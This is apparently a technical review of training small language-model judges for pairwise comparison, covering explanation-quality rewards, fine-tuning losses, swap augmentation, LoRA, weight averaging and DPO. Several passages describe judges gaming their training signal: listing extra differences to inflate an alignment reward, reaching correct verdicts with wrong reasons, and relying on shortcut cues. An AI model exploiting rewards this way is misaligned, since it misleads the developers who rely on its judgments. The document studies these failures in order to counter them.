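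Thinking added about ten points at every size, with the largest gains on reasoning. The smallest model stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety, no better than guessing. For the 4-billion-parameter model, thinking took 1.8 times as much computation. Showing the same model seven worked examples instead took about eight times as much and added only 4.5 points. On safety, however, a written list of criteria raised the 4-billion-parameter model to 95.3% without thinking, compared with 87.7% with thinking.

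The study changed only how the models were prompted, so it doesn't show whether a judge learns more from training on pairs with explanations than from training on the same pairs without them.

Zhang and colleagues compared training with and without reasoning, using an 8-billion-parameter model that rated single responses. To get the reasoning, they had DeepSeek-R1 attempt each rating 16 times and kept the first attempt that matched the human score. They measured the model's agreement with people using Kendall's tau, where 1 means two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Before this training, the model averaged 0.197 across eight measures. Training on the reasoning and the ratings raised the average to 0.281, while training on the ratings alone gave 0.191.

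This favours explanations, but the comparison did not isolate their effect. The starting model had already been trained to reason before answering, and ratings-only training removed that step. The ratings-only version also appears to have been trained on all the tasks together, whereas the others were each trained on one. Results also varied, and agreement on how engaging a short story was fell from 0.275 to 0.048 after training with reasoning.

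Ye and colleagues came closer to holding the pairs fixed. They trained their judge on maths comparisons with and without explanations, and the two versions were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. They suggest that the responses already contained the working, so the judge's own explanation added little.

The versions differed when the training data contained a misleading pattern. Ye and colleagues lengthened the correct answer in some training pairs by adding a rephrased copy of its text, then tested the judges on pairs where the wrong answer had the extra length. Once more than about a third of the training pairs had the pattern, the judge trained without explanations did significantly worse than the one trained with them. When they altered the format of the answers instead, the gap appeared at about a fifth of the pairs. Real preference data often favours long responses, so training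 with explanations could matter more than the tie on ordinary pairs suggests.

### A correct verdict with a poor explanation

In the pens example, a poor explanation led to the correct choice of Response A. The same happened with Con-J, the judge that Ye and colleagues trained, on a question about how many metres of line soldiers had to build per day to finish a job. Con-J chose the correct answer, 475 metres, but its explanation described the wrong answer as accurate and missed the calculation error. As Con-J's verdicts improved with training, its explanations became more correct but agreed less often with its verdicts, according to GPT-4o's ratings.

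Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how common the problem is. They compared models' explanations with the notes that people had written for HelpSteer3. Another model extracted the main points from each text and calculated how well they matched, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's points that appear in the human note, and recall is the share of the note's points that the model found. If the note has two points and the model makes three, with one in common, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4.

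By this measure, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a flawed explanation, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge trained to reason. On maths problems, correct answers almost never came with invalid working. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of possible answers, because a model can guess between A and B but is unlikely to guess the solution to an equation.

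The percentages probably overstate how many explanations are bad. A judge may give a good reason that the annotator left out of a short note, and this method would count it as a mismatch.

Wang and colleagues then used the match in training. Their method, RM-NLHF, gives a judge no reward for a wrong verdict and 1 for a correct one, plus a bonus if F1 is above 0.5. Most of their 164,000 training pairs had no human notes, so they used the pairs that did to train a second model to predict the bonus for the rest. They kept training this model as the judge changed, because a fixed version became less accurate.

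The bonus improved a 7-billion-parameter judge on all seven tests. On HelpSteer3, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 73.8%. The seven scores average 63.4%, up from 61.6% without the bonus, although the paper gives the overall average as 64.8%. The judge's explanations also contained 4,436 different verbs and adjectives, up from 1,633, with more criticism such as "incorrect" and less general praise such as "comprehensive".

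Better explanations also seem to make a judge more useful for training other models. Wang and colleagues used their judge to train a chatbot, and four large models compared its answers with those of a chatbot trained with the verdict-only judge. They preferred the first chatbot's answers 52% of the time and the second's 39% of the time, and the rest were ties. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found that the quality of a judge's reasoning helped predict the results of such training, beyond what its verdict accuracy predicted.

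### DeCert: scoring the justification

Human-written notes are scarce, and an explanation can be sound without resembling one. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents DeCert, a method that gives an explanation three scores between 0 and 1 without using a reference text.

**Soundness** measures whether the claims are true and follow from one another. An automatic checker rates how well the evidence supports each claim and how well the claim follows from earlier ones, then multiplies the two ratings. A conclusion cannot score higher than the lowest-scoring claim it rests on. If "Response B treats $2 as the price of one pen" scores 0.2, the conclusion drawn from it, "so its total is wrong", scores at most 0.2.

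**Coverage** measures whether the explanation deals with the issues that matter. GPT-4o-mini reads the question and responses, but not the judgment, and lists up to six issues with weights from 1 to 3. Each issue can match only one claim:

coverage = Σ(weight × match × claim validity) / Σ(weight)

Suppose the list for the pens contains B's wrong total, with weight 3, and A's lack of working, with weight 1. An explanation that identifies only the wrong total scores 3/4. The explanation that praises A for being short scores 0.

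**Decision support** measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict. For science and programming questions, correctness has a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. DeCert adds the weights of the criteria shown to favour the winner and subtracts those shown to favour the loser. It also subtracts any criterion that the explanation ignores, on the assumption that it might have gone the other way. An explicit tie counts as zero. The resulting margin becomes a score:

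decision support = (1 + margin) / 2

If these weights applied to the pens, the scores for a verdict of A would be:

| What the explanation establishes | Margin | Decision support |
|---|---|---|
| A is better on correctness, and the other criteria are tied | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| A is better on correctness, with nothing on the other criteria | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 | 0.40 |
| A is better on clarity, with nothing on the other criteria | 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70 | 0.15 |

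The second row shows a drawback. An explanation can identify the error that decides the case and still get a low score because it doesn't discuss anything else.

The combined score is the geometric mean:

Q = (soundness × coverage × decision support)^(1/3)

If any part scores 0, Q is 0. The explanation that praises A's brevity might be sound, since A is short, but its coverage is 0, so its Q is 0. An explanation with scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.70 gets a Q of 0.81.

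Sun and colleagues applied these scores to eight judgments of each of about 12,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. When the eight included both correct and incorrect verdicts, they paired the best judgment with the worst, always ranking a correct verdict above an incorrect one. When all eight were correct, they paired the judgments with the highest and lowest Q if the two scores differed by more than 0.25. In about 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs, both judgments reach the same correct verdict and only their explanations differ in quality.

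One such pair concerned the time light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A gave the correct answer, 6.62 hours. Response B divided by 3,600 instead of multiplying and got about five minutes. Both judgments favoured A. One identified the conversion error and scored 0.981. The other described five minutes as "factually correct" and favoured A for using the standard rounded speed of light. It scored 0.488, with full marks for decision support but only 0.232 for soundness and 0.5 for coverage.

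To see what the explanation scores added, Sun and colleagues also trained judges on data from the same source that they had selected by verdict alone. Both versions wrote explanations, so the experiment tests the value of choosing good explanations rather than of having them at all. The results were:

| Judge | RM-Bench, verdict only | RM-Bench, DeCert | JudgeBench, verdict only | JudgeBench, DeCert |
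|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.5 | 76.2 | 48.3 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3 | 67.0 | 39.1 | 42.6 |

A pair counts towards the JudgeBench scores only if the judge was right in both orders of the responses. DeCert improved both models' overall scores on both tests, but the Llama judge got slightly worse at JudgeBench's maths and reasoning questions. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, still scored higher on JudgeBench than either judge, at 59.8.

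Much of the Llama judge's improvement came from the pairs with matching verdicts. Adding them to verdict-only training raised its accuracy in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench, though part of the gain may have come from having more training examples. The scoring formula also mattered. When Sun and colleagues selected pairs using an ordinary average of the three scores, accuracy was 43.0%, lower than without any such pairs.

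DeCert's explanations were also more likely to change when the evidence changed. Sun and colleagues edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important issue changed. The share of explanations with an updated assessment of that issue rose from 64.5% to 88.9% for Llama and from 87.2% to 93.4% for Qwen. Sun and colleagues note that this doesn't prove that the explanations reflect how the model reached its decision.

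### RightDiff: matching the evidence

After teaching a small model to imitate the teacher's four steps, Chen and colleagues trained it further with rewards. Like RM-NLHF, *RightDiff* compares the judge's points with a reference, but the reference comes from the teacher's verified explanations rather than directly from human notes. The reward is a product:

reward = verdict × alignment

The verdict term is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if not. Alignment is the average match between the judge's claims and the reference points. With three reference points matched at 1, 0.5 and 0, a correct verdict earns 0.5. A correct verdict with no matching reasons earns 0 here but 1 under RM-NLHF.

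A judge could try to raise its score by listing as many differences as possible. *RightDiff* therefore counts only the first n claims, where n is the number of reference points, and lets each claim match only one point. Without the limit on claims, the average number of listed differences rose from 3.3 to 8.1.

Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of reward on Qwen3-8B. They also measured spurious correctness, the rate of correct verdicts whose reasons did not match the reference:

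| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% |
| Plus reward for verdicts alone | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% |
| Plus verdict and alignment, added | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2% |
| Plus verdict and alignment, multiplied | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% |

Rewarding only the verdicts improved the RewardBench score but nearly doubled spurious correctness and lowered the score on RM-Bench, where style is often misleading. This is the clearest evidence here that a judge can become more accurate on one test while its reasoning gets worse.

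*RightDiff* and DeCert reached almost the same RM-Bench score from the same base model, 76.1 and 76.2. DeCert used about 12,000 comparisons, while Chen and colleagues selected 55,000 for training. Since the projects used different data and training methods, the scores do not show which way of checking explanations is better.

### Who checks the checker?

All three methods depend on models to assess explanations, and those models make mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested their checker on 49 explanations that they had labelled themselves. GPT-5-mini was right only 49% of the time when asked directly whether an explanation was correct, but 86% of the time (42 of 49) when it compared the explanation's main points with a human note. The note evidently made the task much easier, but 49 examples are too few for a precise estimate.

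Sun and colleagues tested DeCert by planting flaws in 2,000 judgments. The combined score fell noticeably for 92.0% of those with a reversed verdict and 89.5% of those with invented evidence, but for only 67.4% of those with key issues removed. It also fell for about a fifth of the explanations with added details that were true but irrelevant, which should have made no difference.

The explanations probably miss issues because the list that GPT-4o-mini draws up is incomplete. On 500 human-annotated comparisons, the model found only 29% of the issues that people had identified. GPT-4o found 30% and cost about 17 times as much per token. An explanation can therefore get full marks for coverage and still miss something that a person would consider important.

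Some evidence beyond DeCert's own measure suggests that it improves explanations. On a separate test based on points written by people, training raised the base model's score from 0.206 to 0.262, even though it used no human explanations. That is a real improvement, but the score is still low.

For *RightDiff*, a Qwen model wrote the reference evidence, another Qwen model matched the judge's claims to it, and the judge was built on Qwen3. When Chen and colleagues tested the judge's reasoning on HelpSteer3, they used Qwen3.7-Max to convert the comparisons into reference evidence. The 4.6% spurious correctness rate in that test therefore partly measures agreement between related models. People reading the same explanations might find more faults.

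## Supervised fine-tuning on verdicts and explanations

Once each pair has a label and an explanation, the developer can train the small model to reproduce them. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the same procedure that teaches a chatbot to answer questions, except that the example outputs are judgments.

### One training record

Each comparison becomes a single piece of text. For the pens problem, the record might contain:

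| Part | Text | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Compare the two responses. Explain which is better, then give your verdict, A or B. | Input |
| Question | A shop sells pens at three for $2. How much do twelve pens cost? | Input |
| Response A | $8. | Input |
| Response B | Solution. Step 1: each pen costs $2. Step 2: 12 × $2 = $24. Twelve pens cost $24. | Input |
| Explanation | Twelve pens make four groups of three, and each group costs $2, so the total is $8. Response A gives that figure. Response B treats $2 as the price of one pen and gets $24. | Output |
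| Verdict | A | Output |

Markers before and after each response show the model where one ends and the next begins. Without them, headings inside a response, or a line such as "Verdict: B", could look like part of the record's structure.

### What the loss counts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the output, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is low when the correct token gets a high probability:

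loss = −(1/T) × Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the input, y₁ to y_T are the output tokens in the record, and π is the model's probability for the correct token. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average.

Developers usually mask the input, leaving its tokens out of the sum. The model still reads the question and both responses, but it does not learn to write them. Without the mask, the record above would also train the judge to produce Response B, including its wrong price. Two long responses can contain several times as many tokens as the judgment, so the judge would mostly be trained to imitate the chatbots under test.

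A low loss does not prove that a judge has learned to compare evidence. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes two models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, trained to find the step where an AI agent went wrong, with the loss computed only on the answer tokens. Accuracy rose from 5.5% and 51.4% to at least 99.7% (310 of 311 held-out records) in every run. Further tests indicated that the trained models relied on a cue in the records, so the scores did not show that they checked one step against another.

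### The verdict's share of the loss

If an explanation has 150 tokens and the verdict has one, the verdict gets about 0.7% of the weight in a loss that counts every token equally. A model can therefore lower its loss substantially by learning to write like the teacher, without its verdicts improving much.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector*, Agand (2026) reports this problem with a 3-billion-parameter model that checks statements about company accounts. The model gave its label first and then an analysis of about 150 tokens. Its loss fell quickly, but it mostly chose the most common label and followed it with fluent, generic analysis. When a small change to a record should have reversed the label, the model's accuracy was close to random.

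The problem is probably less severe when the explanation comes first. Once a judge has written that Response B "gets $24, which is wrong", the verdict is nearly determined. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined 279 judgments in which the reasoning came before the verdict, and the probability of the chosen verdict was never below 0.99998. A token that certain adds almost nothing to the loss, so giving it extra weight would have little effect. The tokens that determine the verdict are in the explanation, and averaging the loss evenly gives a word like "wrong" the same weight as "the".

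For label-first output, Agand multiplied the loss on the two main labels by 50. One label then has a weight of 50 and the analysis has 150, so the label makes up a quarter of the total. The heavier weight made training unstable, and at one point the model switched from labelling everything false to labelling everything true in a single step. Agand capped the loss on each token to prevent this. The model then began to overuse a third label, where mistakes seemed to be penalized less, until Agand cut that label's weight to 10.

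Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, used a gentler method to train an 8-billion-parameter model to detect unsafe prompts. They averaged the loss separately over the reasoning, the label, the explanation and the formatting, then took a weighted sum of the averages. They found that the exact weights mattered little. If a judge were trained this way on an explanation and a verdict with equal weights, the verdict would get half the weight in the loss, however long the explanation was.

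Another option is to train the model to produce the label and the explanation as two separate tasks. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) reports that this beat training it to produce both in a single output on all four datasets tested, by 0.6 to 6.1 points. A judge trained this way can give its verdict without writing an explanation, but then it has no written reasoning to draw on. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Our Own Jev*, trained models that generate no text and return a probability for each option. Explanations can contribute to such models only through an additional training loss. None of these systems was a pairwise judge that explains its verdicts, so it is uncertain how much such a judge would gain from the same changes.

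### PandaLM and JudgeLM

Two projects from 2023 established the basic method. For *PandaLM*, Wang and colleagues took instructions from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000, and collected responses from five models of about 7 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 chose the better response in each pair, gave a short reason and wrote its own reference answer. The researchers discarded pairs where GPT-3.5's choice changed with the order of the responses.

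In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) had GPT-4 score answers from 11 open models on a scale of 1 to 10 and explain the scores. The data cost about $4,000. JudgeLM learned to write the scores for two answers before the explanation, and the answer with the higher score wins.

| | PandaLM-7B | JudgeLM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA-7B | Vicuna-7B |
| Training examples | 300,000 | 100,000 |
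| Source of labels and explanations | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Order of output | Verdict, reason, reference answer | Scores, explanation |
| Learning rate (size of each adjustment) | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Passes through the data (epochs) | 2 | 3 |
| Graphics cards | 8 | 8 |
| Length limit | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Agreement with people | 59.3% | 65.1% |

The last row comes from PandaLM's test set of 999 human-labelled pairs, which allowed ties. GPT-3.5 scored 63.0% and GPT-4 scored 66.5%, so each small judge scored below its teacher. A 33-billion-parameter JudgeLM reached 75.2%.

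In JudgeLM's best-known result, the 33-billion-parameter model agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time. The finished 7-billion-parameter judge agreed with GPT-4 on 81.1% of pairs. Zhu and colleagues compare the larger model's result with the 82% agreement between people on MT-Bench, but matching GPT-4, the model's teacher, on questions from the same collection as the training data is easier than matching a person on new ones.

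Wang and colleagues also trained a version of PandaLM on verdicts alone, and its accuracy was 47.2%, against 59.3% for the full version. A judge that always chose the second response would also have scored 47.2%, because that response was favoured in 472 of the 999 test pairs. The verdict-only version had therefore apparently learned very little from 300,000 labels, and its training run may have failed. The full version was also trained on reference answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanations.

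Zhu and colleagues found that putting the scores before or after the explanation made little difference to accuracy. With 3,500 training examples, agreement with GPT-4 was 75.9% when the scores came first and 75.5% when the explanation did. They kept the scores first for speed. On eight graphics cards, the 7-billion-parameter judge handled 5,000 pairs in 3 minutes without explanations and 50 minutes with them.

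Increasing the data to 100,000 examples raised the same model's agreement from 75.9% to 83.7%. The 33-billion-parameter model reached 85.4% with 3,500 examples, so increasing the model's size almost fivefold helped more than increasing the data almost thirtyfold.

### Training on both orders

PandaLM's filter removes labels that depend on the order of the responses, but the trained judge can still develop a position bias. Swap augmentation addresses this by adding a second copy of each record with the responses exchanged and the label reversed. In the pens record, the $24 solution becomes Response A, the $8 answer becomes Response B, and the verdict changes to B.

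The explanation has to change as well, or it will attribute the correct price to the wrong response. A simple find-and-replace can fail, because changing every "Response A" to "Response B" and then every "Response B" to "Response A" leaves only "Response A". Phrases such as "the first answer" also need correcting.

Zhu and colleagues tested swap augmentation on the 7-billion-parameter judge with 3,500 examples:

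| | Without swapping | With swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with GPT-4 | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| Same result in both orders | 73.5% | 78.9% |
| Result shifted towards the first answer | 19.8% | 15.3% |
| Result shifted towards the second answer | 6.7% | 5.8% |

The judge became more consistent, but it still favored the first answer, and its agreement with GPT-4 barely changed. Consistency alone is a weak goal, since a judge can pick the same wrong answer in both orders. Consistent accuracy avoids that problem by counting only pairs judged correctly in both orders.

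One of Zhu and colleagues' examples of a successful judgment contains the kind of mistake that a model could learn from careless swapping. The task was to categorise four flowers, and one answer only repeated the list. JudgeLM gave the good answer 8 and the other 2 in both orders, but in the second order its explanation credited the good answer to Assistant 1 in one sentence and to Assistant 2 in the next.

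Swapping doubles the number of records, so some developers use methods that need fewer. *Atla Selene Mini* describes training on pairs with the responses in random order. For *Prometheus 2*, Kim and colleagues used 100,000 pairs with the verdict A and 100,000 with the verdict B. Training on a balanced set does not reward favouring one letter, but the set does not include each pair in both orders.

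### Training with and without reference answers

A small judge may not know enough to spot an error. JudgeLM once accepted the claim that the chipmakers Intel and AMD were mainly cloud-software companies, and scored the answer 8 out of 10. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a reference answer to the input, a method they call reference support. For the question about pens, the reference answer would be a worked solution ending in $8.

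A judge trained only with references may not do well without them, and the reverse. Zhu and colleagues' remedy, reference drop, randomly replaces some training records with versions that have no reference. Agreement with GPT-4, again for the 7-billion-parameter judge with 3,500 examples, was:

| Training data | Tested without references | Tested with references |
|---|---|---|
| Without references | 75.9% | 73.1% |
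| With references | 75.7% | 80.2% |
| Mixed, using reference drop | 76.9% | 80.4% |

The judge trained without references did worse when it received them, even though they should have made its task easier. The judge trained on the mixture did best in both tests, but its lead over the judge trained with references was small.

These gains did not fully carry over to the complete dataset. With 100,000 examples and none of the three methods, the 7-billion-parameter judge agreed with GPT-4 on 83.7% of pairs without references. The finished version, which used all three, scored 81.1% on the same test. Consistency when the two responses swapped places rose only from 82.6% to 83.6%. The main benefit at full scale was a single judge that could work with or without a reference.

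### Ties and missing text

If some pairs have no winner, the developer needs a way to represent that in the records. Wang and colleagues gave PandaLM a third label, "Tie", which stays the same when the responses change places. JudgeLM declares a tie when its two scores are equal. *LMUnit* (2024), which describes a model that scores responses against specific requirements, adds a term to the loss for pairs labelled as ties:

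tie loss = (score₁ − score₂)²

Scores of 5 and 3 add 4 to the loss, and equal scores add nothing.

Prometheus 2 can answer only A or B in pairwise mode. To test it on ties, Kim and colleagues had it score the responses separately and checked whether the scores matched. The 7-billion-parameter version agreed with human votes from MT-Bench 50.5% of the time with ties included and 70.8% with ties left out.

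Ties can also be too rare to tell from a test score whether a judge has learned them. They make up 105 of PandaLM's 999 test pairs, so a judge that never declared one could still score 89.5%. Wang and colleagues also recorded a tie whenever PandaLM changed its verdict after the two responses were swapped, so some of its ties may reflect inconsistent judging rather than equally good responses.

Long responses cause a different problem because they may be cut off. Wang and colleagues limited PandaLM's inputs to 1,024 tokens, and Response 2 comes last in the input. If the instructions and question take up 200 tokens and each response has 500, the total is 1,200, so the last 176 tokens of Response 2 are removed. If Response B in the pens problem lost its ending, the $24 might be removed too, and the judge would be trained on an explanation that criticises a figure it could not see. Many such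 examples could teach a judge to invent errors or to reject any response that stops abruptly.

If the limit applies to the whole record, truncation removes the explanation and verdict first, so the record may lose what the model is supposed to learn. Swap augmentation does not solve either problem. If the limit applies to the input, each copy of the pair would lose the end of a different response. It is safest to count the tokens beforehand and either raise the limit or leave out the records that exceed it. Weng and colleagues dropped the one record that exceeded their limit.

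### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model and needs enough memory to keep track of all the changes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For a weight matrix W, the model uses:

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number such as 8 or 16, and α sets the strength of the change. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights. Its adapter at rank 16 has 131,072 weights, about 0.8% as many.

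Adapters also save storage. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a rank-8 adapter of 17.6 megabytes for a model of about a gigabyte. A developer can therefore keep one base model and a separate adapter for each task, as Zangooei and colleagues did for their six criteria.

LoRA can produce a less accurate judge than full fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter PandaLM both ways, and its verdicts matched people's on 66.9% of pairs after full fine-tuning and 61.9% with LoRA. This is one comparison on a model far larger than the judges discussed here, so the gap may differ at 8 billion parameters.

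With few labels, the results depend largely on what the judge has to learn. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports that LoRA training on 256 human labels raised a judge's score from 43.7% to 88.1% on LLMBar, where the wrong response is often the more polished one, but did not help on JudgeBench. The initial LLMBar score, which is below 50%, suggests that the untrained judge often preferred the more polished response. A simple classifier that read the frozen model's internal activations reached 77.4% on LLMBar, so the model already contained much of the information it needed. A few hundred examples may be enough to correct a consistent bias of this kind, but they are less likely to teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before.

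### Prometheus 2 and weight averaging

Kim and colleagues wanted a single judge that could score responses and compare them. They already had 20,000 instructions with five responses each, scored from 1 to 5. They paired the responses to each instruction in all ten possible ways, which gave them 200,000 comparisons, and used the scores to pick the winners. GPT-4 wrote a new explanation for each pair, describing what the two responses had in common and how they differed.

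The obvious next step was to train one model on both kinds of record. With Mistral-7B as the base, however, this made the judge worse at scoring than one trained on scores alone. Kim and colleagues instead trained a pointwise judge and a pairwise judge separately from the same starting model, then combined their weights. The simplest version is a weighted average:

θ_final = α × θ_point + (1 − α) × θ_pair

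Here α is the pointwise judge's share, and is unrelated to the α in LoRA. The released models used a variant that randomly drops some of the changes made in training and scales up the rest. The results for Mistral-7B were:

| Training | Pointwise: correlation with GPT-4 | Pairwise: agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise only | 0.539 | 64.8% |
| Pairwise only | – | 72.6% |
| Both together | 0.485 | 73.1% |
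| Separate, then averaged | 0.624 | 73.5% |

Averaging helped mainly with pointwise scoring. Its pairwise result was only 0.4 points better than joint training's, and it was 5.4 points worse on one of the three pairwise tests. The pointwise average may be slightly too high because it includes a result of 0.659 on one test, for which the main results table gives 0.617. Using the lower number would reduce the average to 0.610, still a large advantage over joint training.

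Combining any two models can smooth out random errors, so Kim and colleagues also averaged two pairwise judges that differed only in their random starting conditions. Accuracy fell from 72.6% to 72.2%, which suggests that the benefit came from combining the pointwise and pairwise formats. They tentatively suggest that the two tasks are similar enough for the weights to combine, but different enough to interfere with each other during joint training. How the pairs are made also matters, since joint training beat averaging when Zangooei and colleagues built each pair from a response already in the pointwise data.

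### The Selene Mini recipe

*Atla Selene Mini* gives a fairly complete account of how its developers trained an 8-billion-parameter judge in 2025. They started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and proceeded as follows:

1. They gathered public datasets of pairwise choices, scores and yes-or-no labels. They used the ArmoRM reward model to remove weak examples from four of the largest, and ran trial trainings to decide which datasets to keep. The final 577,000 examples came from 16 datasets.
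2. For each example, a model wrote one critique arguing for the correct judgment and another arguing for a wrong one. For a tie, the wrong judgment was A or B at random. For a score from 1 to 5, it was two points away from the correct one.
3. An automatic checker looked for critiques that did not support their assigned judgment. This affected 0.8% of the critiques for correct judgments, and the developers removed those.
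4. They included the critique in 70% of the training examples and left only the judgment in the other 30%. In the shorter examples, no explanation dilutes the verdict's share of the loss.
5. They trained for one epoch with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁷, a batch size of 32 and a weight decay of 0.1. The 16-hour run used eight Nvidia H100 cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

The loss had two parts:

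loss = DPO loss + α × SFT loss

The first part, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the correct judgment more likely relative to the wrong one. The second part is the next-token loss described earlier in this section, applied only to the correct judgment and its critique. The developers set α to 1, which gave the two parts equal weight.

The critiques may be after-the-fact justifications, because the model wrote them to support a judgment it already had and the checker did not test whether their claims were true.

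Training raised the model's accuracy from 75.0% to 89.1% on RewardBench and from 65.0% to 86.3% on EvalBiasBench, a test of the biases that Park and colleagues identified. Accuracy fell from 73.0% to 68.8% on LFQA, a set of comparisons between long answers.

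## Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning for judges

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model good judgments to copy but no bad ones to avoid. Suppose the training set contains "Response 1 has an arithmetic error, so Response 2 is better" for one pair and the same sentence with the numbers swapped for another. Ye and colleagues point out that a model can imitate the wording these sentences share without learning to check which response has the error. On the pens problem, such a judge could produce a fluent judgment that wrongly attributes an arithmetic error to the $8 answer.

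Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning both use wrong judgments as well as right ones. For DPO, the developer collects the judgments before training starts, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes new ones throughout training and earns a reward when its verdict is correct.

### The DPO loss for a judgment

When developers use DPO to train a chatbot, each training pair contains a better and a worse answer to a user. For a judge, the pair contains two judgments of the same comparison. With the pens, the preferred judgment might work out that four groups cost $8 and choose A, while the rejected one praises Response B's numbered steps and chooses B. The loss for one pair of judgments is:

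loss = −log σ(β × [g(j⁺) − g(j⁻)])

g(j) = log π(j | x) − log π₀(j | x)

The symbols mean:

- **x:** the input, which contains the instructions, the question and both responses.
- **j⁺ and j⁻:** the preferred and rejected judgments, each with its explanation and verdict.
- **π(j | x):** the probability that the model in training gives to the whole text of judgment j.
- **π₀(j | x):** the probability from the reference model, a frozen copy made before training.
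- **g(j):** how much more likely the judgment has become since training began, on a logarithmic scale.
- **β:** a positive number that controls how far the model moves from the reference. A low β allows more movement.
- **σ:** the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

At the start, the two models are identical, so both g values are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good judgment and halves that of the bad one, the difference between the g values is log 4, or 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

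Because the preference loss depends only on the difference between the two judgments, it can fall while the good judgment becomes less likely, as long as the bad one loses probability faster. Developers often add the SFT loss on the good judgment to prevent this. The preference loss also treats each judgment as a whole. If the rejected judgment correctly notes that Response A shows no working, training can make that remark less likely along with the wrong verdict.

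### Con-J: judgments from the model itself

Con-J samples eight judgments per comparison and builds DPO pairs from them. Judgments with the correct verdict are preferred, and those with the wrong verdict or no clear choice are rejected, which gives up to four pairs. When all eight agree, the pair instead consists of one judgment written with a correct hint and one written with a wrong hint. Ye and colleagues also included the SFT loss, with a weight of one millionth.

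They compared this with SFT on the correct judgments alone. The figures are percentages of verdicts that matched human labels:

| Training | Creative writing | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| SFT on correct judgments | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| DPO without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| DPO with hints | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |

SFT added less than two points in each subject. But SFT was at a disadvantage in this test, because the model was copying judgments it could already write. A stronger teacher's judgments might have taught it more. The wrong judgments also came from the same model, but they gave DPO extra information to learn from.

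### SFR-Judge: 680,000 preference pairs

Wang and colleagues used DPO on a much larger scale to train SFR-Judge, a family of models with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters. The judges compare two responses, score one response from 1 to 5, or decide whether a response meets a requirement. The 680,000 preference pairs were of three kinds:

- **Judgments with explanations (70%).** The 70-billion-parameter teacher wrote both judgments, one with the correct verdict and one with a wrong one.
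- **Verdicts alone (15%).** These were the same judgments without their explanations.
- **Response deduction (15%).** The model receives a question and a correct judgment, and has to reconstruct the responses. The original responses are the preferred output, and an 8-billion-parameter model's attempt is the rejected one.

For the question about pens, a deduction example would include the remark that Response B treats $2 as the price of one pen, and the model would have to write a response with that mistake. Wang and colleagues hoped this would teach the model what good and bad responses look like.

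They tested several versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on seven sets of comparisons:

| Training | Average pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71.3 |
| SFT only | 73.2 |
| SFT and DPO, without the verdict-only pairs | 76.3 |
| SFT and DPO, without response deduction | 80.3 |
| SFT and DPO, with all three kinds of pair | 80.9 |

The full version beat SFT by 7.7 points, but removing the verdict-only pairs cut that gain by 4.6 points. Long explanations seem to weaken the training signal from the verdict in DPO, as they do in SFT, and a modest share of short examples largely corrects this. Response deduction added only 0.6 points. DPO helped less outside pairwise judging, raising accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 82.8% to 85.4%.

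The pairwise scores are somewhat flattering. For six of the seven tests, Wang and colleagues ran the judge with the responses in both orders and reported the better result. Sun and colleagues used a stricter measure in their work on DeCert. They trained two models with SFT and then DPO, and counted how many HelpSteer3 comparisons each judged correctly in one order and in both:

| Model and training | Correct in the original order | Correct in both orders |
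|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 63.9 | 45.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 70.1 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT then DPO | 73.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 65.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 68.5 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT then DPO | 71.5 | 62.9 |

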